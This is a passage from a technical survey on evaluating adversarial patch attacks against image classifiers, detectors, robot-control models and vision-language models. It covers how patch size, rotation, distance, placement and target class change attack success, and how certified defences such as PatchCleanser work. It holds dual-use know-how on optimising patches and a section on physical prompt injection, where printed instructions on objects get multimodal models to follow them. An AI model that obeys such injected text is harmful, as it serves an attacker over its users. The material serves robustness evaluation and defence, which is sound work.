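Size had the largest effect in Fendley and colleagues' experiments. To study it, they kept the patches upright and ran two series of tests. In the first, they fixed the lower limit of the optimisation range at the smallest size and varied the upper limit. In the second, they fixed the upper limit at the largest size and varied the lower limit. They tested every patch on sizes drawn evenly from the full range. Success fell steeply once the patch's side was shorter than about 30% of the image's side.

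On a 224-pixel image, 30% of the side is 67 pixels, so the 50-pixel patches in *ImageNet-Patch* are on the steep part of this curve, where a small error in size could change the score considerably. Shrinking them to 34 pixels, as in the preprocessing fault described earlier, would probably make them much less successful.

Across the two series, shrinking a patch optimised at a large size reduced its success less than enlarging a patch optimised at a small size. Fendley and colleagues suggest that because a large patch has so many pixels, the optimiser relies less on any one of them and finds coarser patterns that persist when the patch shrinks. An attacker who does not know how far away the camera will be should therefore include large sizes in the optimisation.

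Varying the camera's distance gave similar results. A patch at 4 metres looks 1.75 times as wide as one at 7 metres, and one at 10 metres looks 0.7 times as wide. Optimising over this whole range instead of 7 metres alone raised the top tier's mAST from 0.31 to 0.67. Distance was the only parameter for which a wider range clearly helped the bottom tier, whose mAST rose from 0.04 to 0.20. Even within the optimisation range, nearer patches did better. Lennon and colleagues point out that a nearer patch shows more detail, takes up more of the image and is more likely to cover the object the classifier should recognise.

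Part of the benefit of size may therefore come from hiding more of the scene. To make patches less conspicuous, Fendley and colleagues optimised semi-transparent patches with sides 40–50% as long as the image's, and compared each with a smaller opaque patch of the same total opacity. The semi-transparent patches did as well or better, which suggests that a larger pattern helps even when it hides no more of the image in total. However, the comparison may favour the semi-transparent patches, because they had 1,200 optimisation steps and the opaque ones had 500.

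Size can also change which model looks most vulnerable. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted the "plate" patch from *ImageNet-Patch* upright at random positions in 224-pixel images, at its original 50 pixels and at 25 pixels. They counted any change of label as a success, among images that the model classified correctly without the patch:

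| Classifier | 50-pixel patch | 25-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 22% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 35% |
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 36% | 11% |

ResNet-18 is the weakest of the four at 50 pixels, and MobileNet-V2 is the weakest at 25. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, barely helps ResNet-50 against the 50-pixel patch but cuts the success of the 25-pixel patch by almost half, so how useful the defence looks depends on the patch size tested. The percentages include errors that a plain square of the same size would cause, and the comparison has no control patch to measure them.

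### Size in detectors, robots and multimodal models

Attacks on person detectors usually aim to make the detector miss the person. *AdvART* (Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues, 2023) uses patches that resemble works of art, sized relative to the person wearing them. The test treats the detector's boxes on unpatched photographs as correct, so mean average precision (mAP) starts at 100% and a lower value means a stronger attack. Against YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector, patches of relative size 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 lowered mAP to 55.7%, 8.81% and 5.32% respectively.

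Increasing the patch size from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered mAP by 47 points, but increasing it from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered it by only another 3.5. How much size appears to matter therefore depends on which sizes are tested. These figures also lack a control patch at each size, so they don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of a larger square hiding more of the person.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era*, corrected for this. They attacked six detectors and five small vision-language models, which take an image and a text request and can return a box around the requested object. They first covered part of the person with a plain grey square and kept only the images in which the model still found the person. Their success rate is the share of those images in which the adversarial patch made the model fail.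 They varied the patch's side from 25% to 100% of the shorter side of the person's box.

In Liang and colleagues' tests, success generally rose with patch size, though not at every step, and the models stayed in broadly the same order. The dips may come partly from the grey-square control, because a larger square hides more people and so changes which images count. The order reversed in Kimhi and colleagues' results, but the comparisons differ. Liang and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each model, and success rates at their standard size ranged from 9.2% to 78.3%. A change of size is less likely to reverse gaps that wide.

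Models that control robots show some of the sharpest size thresholds. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested patches against *OpenVLA*, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Patches covering up to 1% of the image area had modest success, while those covering 2% succeeded 77% of the time and those covering 5% succeeded 99% of the time. Results from the three random seeds differed most between 2% and 3%, where success rises steeply with patch size. Testing only one patch in that range could give a misleading score, so an evaluator needs several independently optimised patches around the threshold.

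In *TAPDreamer* (2026), an even smaller change in size had a larger effect. The attack targeted FastWAM, a robot model, on 40 simulated tasks with 50 trials each. Increasing the patch's area from 3.35% to 3.96% of the image reduced the robot's task success from 65.60% to 3.85%. If the patch kept the same shape, its width grew by only about 9%. A random patch with the same area and position changed task success only from 90.80% to 89.25%, so the extra covered area cannot explain the drop.

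Task completion falls more gradually as the patch grows in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), where the attacker optimised a patch on one robot model and used it against another. With patches covering 3%, 5%, 7% and 10% of the area, the robot completed 79.75%, 61.50%, 39.00% and 20.75% of its tasks. The attacks and robot models differ between these three papers, so it is unclear whether the transfer to another model caused the more gradual decline.

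These results, together with the 30% of the side (9% of the area) found for ResNet-50, make a universal minimum size unlikely. The evaluator therefore has to find the range of sizes where success rises steeply for each combination of model and attack. Results more consistently show that larger patches succeed more often. *PhysPatch* (2025), for example, reports that success rose as patches grew from 90 to 150 pixels wide on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2. But size cannot make up for every bad pose. In *AdvScene*'s experiments, patches of every size were less successful outside a favourable range of distances and angles.

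### Rotation within the patch's own plane

A patch optimised only in the upright position hardly works at any other angle. In Lennon and colleagues' top and middle tiers, such patches succeeded almost 100% of the time at 0° but much less often when the test included any roll, so they scored only 0.08 and 0.06 over a full turn.

Including rotation in the optimisation changed this considerably. In the top tier, mAST rose each time the rotation range widened, reaching 0.81 for patches optimised over the full circle. In the middle tier, it reached 0.50 at ±90° and then levelled off, as the difference between 0.50 and 0.49 is too small to mean much with five classes. In the bottom tier, it never exceeded 0.04.

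Some patches also worked well outside the angles they were made for. The ±45° range covers a quarter of the circle, so a patch that always succeeded inside it and never outside would score 0.25. The top tier scored 0.49 and the middle tier 0.35. At least 0.24 and 0.10 of those scores, respectively, must therefore come from angles the optimiser never sampled, although each patch has to be tested to find out whether it works there.

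Fendley and colleagues widened the rotation range in steps of 36° and tested the patches at all angles. As the range grew, the patches' best success rate fell, but their average success rate rose. The researchers described this result as "jack-of-all-trades, master-of-none".

The findings of Lennon and colleagues largely agree with those of Fendley and colleagues, although Lennon and colleagues present them as a contrast because wider ranges generally helped in their experiments. Their measure, mAST, is an average, and Fendley and colleagues also found that the average rises. An average can't reveal a lower peak, but Lennon and colleagues note that one appears in their curves. Their middle-tier patches succeeded almost every time at 0° when optimised upright, and between 40% and 80% of the time at every angle when optimised over the full circle.

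If the attacker can fix a middle-tier patch upright in front of a level camera, the patch optimised upright is stronger, but if the camera could be at any angle, the patch optimised over the full circle scores 0.49 against the upright patch's 0.06. An evaluator who wants to know how badly a model can fail at one known angle should optimise at that angle, because a patch made for all angles would understate the danger.

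Guesmi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in attacks on detectors. Their patch lowered YOLOv4-tiny's mAP to 8.81%, and a rival patch made with an image generator lowered it to a similar 8.67%. They had optimised their patch with rotations of up to 20° and changes of size and lighting, while the rival's figure comes from optimisation and testing without any transformations. When they added transformations to the rival's optimisation, the rival patch became noticeably weaker. Ranking patches by success at a single pose therefore favours those made for that pose.

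### Why a wider range lowers the peak

A printed patch has only one pattern, which has to work at every angle in the optimisation range. For each rotated copy, the optimiser maps the gradient back to the upright pattern and combines it with the gradients from the other angles. Suppose a vertical stripe near the top of the patch makes the classifier favour the target class. After a quarter turn, the stripe is horizontal and near one side, where it might have no effect or even favour another class. In the second case, the gradient at 90° weakens the stripe while the gradient at 0° strengthens it.

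Fendley and colleagues suggest that competition between parts of the pattern may explain why a patch's peak success falls when the range of rotations widens, but they did not test this. If the patch only ever appears upright, each part can specialise for that angle. Over a wide range, the optimiser has to select parts that contribute something at many angles, even if they contribute less at any one of them. One test would be to force the pattern to look the same after every quarter turn. If competition between angles is the cause, such a patch should lose less of its peak success when the range widens.

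The logarithm in Brown and colleagues' objective has a similar effect because it gives bad failures a heavy weight. The optimiser therefore trades some probability at the best angles for fewer failures at the worst ones, which produces a flatter curve with a lower peak.

Some of the loss may also reflect the amount of optimisation. Lennon and colleagues used the same 6,400 images for every patch, whatever its rotation range. That is about 70 images per degree for a range of ±45°, but only about 18 for the full circle. A patch for all angles might recover part of its peak success with a longer run. To separate the two causes, an evaluator could optimise the wide-range patch until its success stops improving and then compare the peaks again.

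### The choice of target class

The target class can matter as much as the pose. When Fendley and colleagues used random patch positions in both optimisation and testing, the 15 most effective target classes had an average success rate of 94.8%, the middle 15 averaged 84.2%, and the 15 least effective averaged 34.9%. The highest rate was 98.4%, for "banjo", and the lowest was 6.3%, for "alp". Ranking classes by their results exaggerates such differences somewhat, because the top classes owe part of their rank to luck, but luck alone could hardly produce a gap of more than 90 points.

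Lennon and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning classes to tiers before the main experiments. The tiers kept the same order in all twelve rows of the table above. Extending the roll range from ±90° to ±180° raised mAST by 0.16 in the top tier but did not change it in the other two. The average mAST over all 15 classes rose from 0.39 to 0.44, with the entire increase coming from the five classes in the top tier.

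Nobody has a firm explanation for why some targets are so much easier. Fendley and colleagues suggest that an object's usual size, its flexibility or the uniformity of its appearance may play a part. The choice of targets can raise or lower every number in a benchmark, so two papers that test the same model over the same angles could report very different robustness if one uses banjos and the other uses mountains. The 100 classes that Fendley and colleagues picked at random give a fairer estimate for ImageNet as a whole, while the 15 that Lennon and colleagues chose for their differences are better for showing how results differ between classes.

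### Turning the patch away from the camera

Yaw behaves differently from roll. Patches optimised with no yaw scored 0.34 in the top tier, so they worked at moderate yaw without being optimised for it. But all patches failed at large enough angles. In the experiments of Lennon and colleagues, success dropped steeply at about 60° and reached zero by 70° in almost every case, even for patches optimised over ±60°.

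Lennon and colleagues attribute the cutoff to foreshortening. At 60° a patch appears half as wide as it does from the front, and at 70° about a third as wide. Up to the cutoff, widening the yaw range extended the interval in which top patches succeeded at least 90% of the time, but the gains shrank with each step, from 0.09 for the first 20° to 0.04 for the last. A patch that always worked within 65° of frontal and never beyond would score 0.72, so the maximum score for any flat patch with this cutoff is well below 1.

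Foreshortening removes pixels and squeezes the pattern in one direction, and the sweep doesn't separate these two effects. A patch turned by 60° covers about the same area as an upright, frontal patch scaled to 71% of its width and height. Testing that smaller patch too would show how much of the loss is due to size alone.

Lennon and colleagues tested only yaw and argue that pitch, which tips the patch backwards or forwards, should be equivalent. That is plausible for the geometry but less certain for the classifier, because photographs have a top and a bottom, and squeezing a pattern vertically differs from squeezing it horizontally. Recent evidence on pitch suggests a similar limit. In the rendered scenes of *AdvSerial* (2026), most earlier patches against pedestrian detectors lost much of their success beyond 60°. Patterns that the paper calls "global texture-based" still succeeded at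 least about 75% of the time between 60° and 90°, perhaps because part of a larger pattern still faces the camera.

Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) report the finest sweep of viewing angles, in *AngleRoCL*. They studied patches that a text-to-image model generates from a description, such as a blue square stop sign, and that an object detector mistakes for a real stop sign. They wrote 15 descriptions, generated 50 patches from each, and viewed every patch from −90° to 90° in 1° steps, producing about 135,000 images. At each angle they averaged the detector's confidence over the 50 patches. This average is not a success rate, because a confidence just below the detection threshold counts almost as much as one just above it.

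For most descriptions, confidence was highest near the front and fell towards the sides, but it fell much less for some descriptions than for others. Adding "detectable at multiple angles in all directions" to the description made the patches less robust. Optimising an extra pseudo-word in the description for its average effect over random viewing angles helped. Ji and colleagues report that this improved the attack across angles by 59% in digital tests and 82% in physical ones, relative to patches generated without it. Here too, averaging over a wide range of angles during optimisation improved the average result, although the optimiser adjusted a word instead of pixels.

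Varying one parameter at a time cannot show whether two parameters make each other's effects worse. A patch might tolerate 40° of roll or 40° of yaw alone but fail when both occur together. Lennon and colleagues checked this by optimising patches over all 16 combinations of four roll ranges and four yaw ranges and testing each patch on a 21 by 21 grid of angles. Along each axis, success followed almost the same pattern as in the separate sweeps, with peaks at the same roll angles. They concluded that roll and yaw interact very little.

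If roll and yaw affect success independently, an evaluator can measure 21 roll angles and 21 yaw angles separately instead of all 441 combinations. However, the evidence is a visual comparison of heat maps, and the grid points are at least 9° apart in yaw and 18° in roll, so the experiment could have missed a narrow interaction. It also kept the camera at 7 metres. Evaluators should test distance and yaw together, because both shrink the patch in the image and are therefore more likely to interact.

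### Transformers and multimodal models

Most image models today are transformers, which cut an image into a grid of squares, often 16 pixels wide, and process each square as a unit called a token. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports that a patch made to fit one token of DeiT, an early vision transformer, became much less effective when shifted by a single pixel, but stayed highly effective when moved to line up exactly with another token. Rotating or resizing a patch also breaks the alignment, so the success rate of such a patch could drop sharply at the first step of a pose sweep, a difficulty that ResNet-50 doesn't have.

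That fragility comes more from the patch than from the model. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) placed patches across the corners of four tokens and optimised them there. On a standard DeiT-S, these patches reduced robust accuracy to 0%, just as aligned ones did. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) proposes a method for making patches that need no alignment. Evaluators who vary a patch's pose on a transformer should therefore randomise its position during optimisation, because otherwise the results will mostly measure misalignment.

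Recent tests on transformers often report an average success rate without showing how success changes with patch size or rotation. *Vision Transformers*, for instance, gives success rates from 40.04% to 99.97% for four versions of the same architecture. The test patches were placed at random and took up 30–60% of the image. If these are fractions of the image's area, as the paper's other figures suggest, the patches' sides were 55–77% as long as the image's. Even if they are fractions of the side, no patch was below the 30% at which success on ResNet-50 began to fall steeply. The models differed widely at these favourable sizes, but the results don't show how quickly success falls as the patch shrinks or turns.

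The most complete sweep on large multimodal models uses printed words instead of an optimised pattern. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put written instructions on everyday objects such as paper bags and checked whether the model followed them. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2, all from 2024 or earlier. The attack works only if the model can read the text, so it isn't strictly an adversarial patch, but the sweep has the same form as one for patches.

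Success again dropped sharply below a certain size, which differed between models. In one simulator, GPT-4o followed the instructions 92% of the time when the object filled 13% of the image's area and 84% of the time when it filled 5%, but only 8% of the time when it filled 3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate had fallen from 72% to 22% when the object filled 9% of the area, and to zero when it filled 5%.

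Rotation reduced the success of text attacks less than it reduces that of an optimised patch. With the text turned by 45°, success across the six models and two simulators was between 34% and 65%, compared with 72–98% for upright text. Success dropped far more sharply with rotation for the upright-only patches of Lennon and colleagues. This is probably because the models had learned to read tilted text from their training data, whereas ordinary training does not teach a classifier to respond to a tilted adversarial pattern.

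In physical tests with a camera on a small vehicle, turning the text 20° away from the camera had little effect. The models followed the text in 53–82% of cases at 45°, but in only 3–31% at 60°. Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to changes of viewpoint, which their results support up to 45°. At 60° it mostly fails, close to the angle at which the patches of Lennon and colleagues failed. Success on GPT-4o also fell with distance, from 93% at 1 metre to 70% at 4 metres and 36% at 5 metres. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which tested printed instructions on models in wearable devices, likewise found that distance had the strongest effect and viewing angle a smaller one.

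## Where on the image the patch is placed

The rotation and distance sweeps on ResNet-50 gave each patch a random position in the image. Other evaluations use other placement rules, and each rule represents a different attacker:

| Placement rule | Attacker it represents |
|---|---|
| Fixed corner | Someone who wants to leave the scene visible, or who controls an overlay that is always in the same place |
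| Uniformly random | Someone who can put a patch in the scene but cannot control how the camera frames it |
| Off the object | Someone who cannot touch the object but can put something beside it |
| On the object | Someone who can put a sticker on a road sign or wear a printed shirt |
| Most salient point | Someone who has the image and the model's gradients, and picks one spot |
| Searched worst case | Someone who can edit the image file and try many positions |

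To keep a patch off the object, the evaluator has to know where the object is. Karmon and colleagues used the corners because a patch there is least likely to cover the main object. Rao and colleagues kept their 8-pixel patches out of the central 10×10 pixels of each 32×32 image. Both rules are approximations, since a large object can reach the corners. If the dataset has bounding boxes, measuring the overlap directly is better.

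A fixed position is easy to reproduce, but it can make a model look far more robust than it is. Rao and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier for GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs. Its error rate was 2.7% without patches, 12.5% with patches near the top left corner, and 95.4% with patches at random positions outside the centre. Both patched figures count an image as an error if any of 33 attempts succeeded, so random placement gave 33 chances to hit a weak spot, while fixed placement used the same spot each time. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 99.9% with fixed placement and 100% with random placement. The corner may matter less on GTSRB because the signs are in the middle of the image and the classifier has learned to ignore the background.

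*LaVAN* reports a similar contrast for universal patches. Karmon and colleagues moved each of their 14 patches across 100 test images in steps of two pixels. These patches could take values outside the normal pixel range. On average, the target class got a probability of at least 90% at 83% of the positions. With the patches in the bottom right corner, it reached that probability in only 43% of attempts. The sweep included positions on top of the main object, which may explain part of the difference.

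### Salient, random and unimportant spots

Fendley and colleagues tested whether patches work best at the most salient point of an image, where the pixels contribute most to the model's prediction. A patch there should hide the best evidence for the true class and replace it with evidence for the target. They found these points from the model's gradients. They then optimised patches at the most salient points, the least salient points or random positions, and tested each patch under all three rules. The table gives average success rates for two groups of target classes:

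| Target classes | Placement in optimisation | Tested at most salient point | Tested at random position | Tested at least salient point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 15 | Most salient | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| | Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| | Least salient | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |
| Least effective 15 | Most salient | 47.5% | 34.3% | 23.8% |
| | Random | 42.7% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| | Least salient | 25.6% | 18.8% | 49.7% |

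For the 15 most effective classes, patches optimised at random positions succeeded 96.0% of the time when placed at the most salient points and 94.8% when placed at random ones. Patches optimised at salient points did about as well (96.0% and 94.5%), and those optimised at the least salient points did worse (88.6% and 84.0%).

Using the same placement rule in optimisation and testing mattered more than choosing salient points. In the middle group, patches optimised for the least salient points succeeded 88.5% of the time when placed there, about as often as patches optimised for the most salient points succeeded at those points. Moving the first set to salient points lowered its success rate to 72.9%. Fendley and colleagues do not report where the least salient points were. If most were near the edges, the patches made for them were in effect optimised for a few positions, which would help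 explain why they did worse elsewhere.

Fendley and colleagues conclude that an attacker can use random positions throughout and lose little. They describe the gain from salient placement as slight and not statistically significant. Patches optimised at random positions scored lower when tested at random positions than at salient ones, by about 1 point in the top group, 6 in the middle and 8 in the bottom. Their advice is therefore safest for target classes that are already easy.

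The same patches also did worse at the least salient locations than at the most salient, by 13 percentage points in the middle group and 19 in the bottom group. The gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because each average covers 15 classes with probably 128 images each (the individual rates are all multiples of 1/128). A benchmark that always puts randomly optimised patches in the least salient parts of the image would understate how well they work elsewhere.

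### Searching for the worst position

The most salient point may not be the best place for a patch. Rao and colleagues searched for a better one while optimising each patch for a single image. After each update to the pattern, their full search tried moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right. It made the move that most increased the classifier's loss, or left the patch in place if none did. Another version, which needed less computation, tried one random direction per step.

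This search helped less when the attack already had a large budget. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on randomly placed patches, an attack with 50 steps and three restarts caused an error rate of 16.8% without the search and 25.7% with it. With the full budget of 33 restarts, the rates were 60.9% and 63.3%. Each restart begins at a new random position, so 33 restarts are already a crude search, and moving the patch adds only 2.4 percentage points. On GTSRB, with the full budget, the search raised the corresponding classifier's error rate from 11.3% to 16.4%.

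Training against searched positions helped more than training against random ones. Under the full attack with location search, the CIFAR-10 classifier had an error rate of 45.1% when trained on searched positions and 63.3% when trained on random ones. But the search needs about five times as many passes through the network. When Rao and colleagues gave both kinds of training the same number of passes, random placement did better on CIFAR-10, with an error rate of 35.7% against 56.5%. A defender with limited computing time may therefore do better to use it on improving the patch patterns used in training than on searching for positions.

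Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, searched for patch positions without access to the model's weights. For each image, they trained a small reinforcement-learning agent to choose positions, using the classifier's output probabilities to calculate its reward. With up to four textured patches, each covering 4% of the image, both the agent and a random search reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to about 1% or less. The agent needed 1,137 queries to the classifier on average, compared with 3,523 for random search. With plain coloured rectangles of adjustable size, the agent covered 5.4% of the image, compared with 16.9% for random search.

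Neither comparison includes patches at unsearched positions, so both measure the advantage of one search over another. The agent also chose the textures or the rectangles' sizes and colours, so position accounts for only part of the result. Karmon and colleagues placed single-image patches near corners without searching for a position. These patches made the classifier output the target class in 91% of the configurations tried, so a tailored pattern often works without a specially chosen position.

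Searching for the best position helps less with a universal patch than with a single-image patch. A universal patch is optimised at many positions on many images, so it keeps features that work almost anywhere. A single-image patch can exploit the exact pixels around it. Karmon and colleagues could move such a patch to another image only if they also copied a wide border from the original, about 25% to each side. Choosing the position and the pattern together gives the attacker more freedom.

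An evaluator can use random positions to estimate how often a universal patch will work when nobody controls where it appears in the frame. For an attacker who edits individual images, the evaluator should optimise a new pattern at each candidate position, because moving a patch optimised for one position in one image would mostly show that it works poorly elsewhere.

### Hiding the object and adding evidence

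A patch can cause an error in two ways: by covering evidence for the true class and by adding evidence for a wrong one. The results of Yang and colleagues on ResNet-50 show the difference. The plain patches were single-coloured rectangles, and the textured ones carried patterns derived from photographs of a class:

| Patch | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Area covered | Success of targeted attack | Area covered |
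|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, colour optimised | 0.0% | 5.4% | 25.9% | 18.5% |
| Textured | 0.3% | 3.1% | 97.6% | 7.8% |

Plain rectangles made the classifier misclassify every image, but they seldom produced a chosen wrong answer, even when they covered more than twice the area. Yang and colleagues explain that a plain patch removes information without adding any. This is nearly right, but colour can carry some information, because optimising it reduced the area needed for the untargeted attack from 6.6% to 5.4%. An evaluator who uses a plain control patch should therefore fix its colour in advance.

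The control patch needs the same shape, size, angle and position in each image as the adversarial patch. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 unpatched images correctly. It gets 60 wrong with the control on the object and 400 wrong with the adversarial patch. Covering the object accounts for 6 percentage points of the error, and the adversarial pattern adds another 34.

Repeating the test with the patches beside the object shows how the two effects combine. If the control now causes 10 errors instead of 60, and the adversarial patch 330 instead of 400, then covering alone explains 50 of the 70 errors the attack lost. The other 20 suggest that the pattern also works better when the patch hides part of the object, leaving less evidence for the correct prediction.

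In a targeted test, a control patch will almost never produce the target class, wherever it is placed, so the evaluator should also record how much the patch lowers the probability of the true class. The location experiment of Fendley and colleagues had no control patch, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point advantage at salient spots came from hiding the object. Patches made for the least salient points succeeded just as often, so covering the object was not essential.

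If the attacker may search for a position, evaluators need to run a separate search for the control patch. A grey square at the adversarial patch's position measures the effect of covering that spot, but the square might reduce accuracy more somewhere else. In *PatchAttack*, plain patches at searched positions reduced the accuracy of all four networks to 0.0%, so an untargeted success rate near 100% under a similar search would not show that an optimised pattern was needed.

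Training a classifier on partly covered images gives little protection against adversarial patches. Rao and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier on images with randomly placed patches of random values. Its error rate against adversarial patches was still 94.5% at the fixed position and 99.9% with the full location search.

### Guarantees over every position

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because the attacker may have tried the wrong pattern or the wrong place. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) showed this with two defences that try to remove a patch before classification. The attacks used only corner patches, which measured 42×42 pixels on ImageNet. When the attacker took the defence into account, robust accuracy fell from 78% to 14% for the first defence and from 56% to 13% for the second.

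Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no patch within stated limits can change the prediction. The quantity to bound is robust accuracy against the best possible attack on each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{p,\,l}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x,p,l)) = y\big]\right]$$

Here f is the classifier, x is an image with true class y, and A pastes a patch with pixel values p at position l. The bracketed condition counts as 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, an image counts as 0 if even one patch at one position causes a wrong prediction. A proof must cover every position, not just the corners, because the attacker can move the patch. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on this quantity, while testing with actual attacks gives an upper bound.

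Chiang and colleagues let each pixel under the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and calculated how much the network's outputs could change. They repeated this for every patch position, or 784 times for a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image. Their best CIFAR-10 model for that patch size had a certified accuracy of 30.3% and an accuracy of only 47.8% on images without patches.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, made certification practical for ImageNet by covering parts of the image with masks. The masks must be large and close enough together that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks in each direction, the spacing s and mask width m are

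$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p+s-1$$

A 32-pixel patch covers 2% of a 224-pixel image. With six masks in each direction, the spacing is 33 pixels and each of the 36 masks is 64 pixels wide.

To certify an image, the evaluator applies every pair of masks to the unpatched image and checks that the classifier is right each time. If an attacker then adds a patch, the classifier is still right whenever one mask covers the patch, whatever the second mask is. If the classifier gives a wrong answer under a mask that leaves the patch exposed, adding the covering mask changes the answer to the correct one. PatchCleanser detects this disagreement, discards the wrong answer and returns the correct one. With a vision transformer, Xiang and colleagues certified 66.4%, 62.1% and 59.0% of ImageNet test images against square patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image area.

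These guarantees hold for any pattern at any position, but they assume a single upright square no larger than the stated size. Xiang and colleagues warn that underestimating the patch's size or shape undermines the defence. When they allowed any upright rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, certified accuracy on 500 images fell from 68.2% to 49.8%. Certified accuracy was 45.8% with two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% for one 2% square.

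Rotation breaks the size assumption even though the patch's area stays the same. An upright mask covers a rotated square only if it also covers the smallest upright box around that square. At 45°, a 32-pixel patch needs a box about 46 pixels wide. The 64-pixel masks above are larger, but their spacing was calculated for a 32-pixel box. A 46-pixel box fits inside one of the masks at only about 41% of its possible positions. At the other positions, the proof no longer applies, though the attack may still fail.

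The simplest remedy is to certify for the larger box. Setting p to 46 enlarges the masks to 75 pixels and lowers certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images for 32-pixel patches and 46.1% for 64-pixel ones, so the result for 46 pixels should lie in between. A certificate for a 32-pixel square holds at every angle only for patches up to about 22 pixels wide, so a guarantee stated for 2% of the image area covers freely rotated squares of only about 1%. Smooth blending at the edges can add another pixel on each side.

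The guarantee for any 1% rectangle also covers only upright rectangles, so it does not solve the problem. A 22-pixel square rotated by 45° is about 31 pixels wide and tall, and none of the six rectangles Xiang and colleagues use to build the masks is that large in both directions.

Even a quarter turn can change a defence's certified accuracy if the patch is not square. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) tested patches with an area of 24 pixels on CIFAR-10. One earlier defence classifies an image from narrow vertical strips and combines the results by vote. Patches 24 pixels wide and one pixel tall reduced its certified accuracy to nearly 0%, because they cross most of the strips. The same patch turned upright would cross far fewer. The paper's own defence certified at least 40% of images for every aspect ratio tested.

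Some methods can also calculate a certificate directly for a rotated shape. Chiang and colleagues trained models against squares and then certified them against diamonds with the same number of pixels. For 25-pixel patches, certified accuracy fell from 30.3% for squares to 30.1% for diamonds on CIFAR-10, and from 59.7% to 53.6% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The small loss on CIFAR-10 suggests that enlarging the square can make certified accuracy needlessly low when the method can handle the actual shape.

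Newer defences keep much the same assumptions. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels and uses the same covering condition. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) replace the two rounds of masking with one and report up to 13.4 points more certified accuracy, but still assume an upright rectangle of known size. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) also covers attacks that the system detects without recovering the right label. Its two main certification measures fell by less than 2% for arbitrary 1% rectangles and less than 4% for two squares, but a third measure fell by 6.4% and 13.0% respectively.

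Computation is also an obstacle to certification. PatchCleanser took about 0.67 seconds per image in its more accurate setting, and *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) still describes certified defences as computationally demanding. An evaluator without enough computing power for certification can try new patterns at many positions, but this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

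## How to choose the range and distribution of transformations

Like a placement rule, a range of angles or sizes represents a particular attacker and camera. An evaluator can get from that situation to a set of test poses in five steps:

1. Name the deployment or threat: what carries the patch, what camera views it and what the attacker controls.
2. List the pose parameters that vary.
3. Set the range of each parameter from measurements.
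4. Decide how often each pose should occur and which parameters change together.
5. Draw the poses, store them and test every model on them.

Choosing a range of transformations without justifying it can make a patch look more effective than it is. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that earlier patch attacks meant to hide stop signs from self-driving cars had chosen a range of sign sizes without giving reasons. When they tested several of these attacks in a driving simulator, the car stopped at the sign every time, even though one attack had an average success rate above 70%.

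### Which parameters vary

Yuan and Zhang vary nine parameters in their reconstructed scenes. They turn the camera (yaw, pitch and roll), move it around the object (azimuth, elevation and distance), change its zoom, and shift the image horizontally and vertically. Few deployments need all nine. Someone who edits an image file can change the patch's position, size and rotation, but there is no camera to model. A camera fixed to a wall doesn't roll, but people walk past it at different distances and turn as they walk.

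The evaluator should also set each parameter that the attacker controls to the value that works best for the attacker, and average only over the others. For example, an attacker chooses the angle of a sticker on a sign once, while the distance to the camera keeps changing. Suppose a patch succeeds 90% of the time when upright and 10% of the time at each of the other three quarter turns. Averaging over all four angles gives 30%, but an attacker who tests the patch before putting it up can choose the upright angle and get 90%.

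### Ranges from measurements

In a driving test, the range of distances has natural limits. The near limit is the car's minimum braking distance from the stop line, because hiding the sign any closer than that no longer affects whether the car can stop in time. Wang and colleagues put this distance at about 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. The far limit is the distance at which the detector stops finding the sign even without a patch.

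Their measurements show why the far limit matters. They printed a stop sign carrying a patch from an earlier attack, filmed it from 45 metres down to 4, and divided the distance into nine bands. Averaged over the bands, YOLOv2, an older detector, missed the patched sign 71.2% of the time and the clean sign 66.4% of the time. Beyond 20 metres it detected neither sign, and between 10 and 20 metres it detected the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one. The patch therefore accounts for only about 5 of the 71 percentage points, and it helped the attack only below 10 metres.

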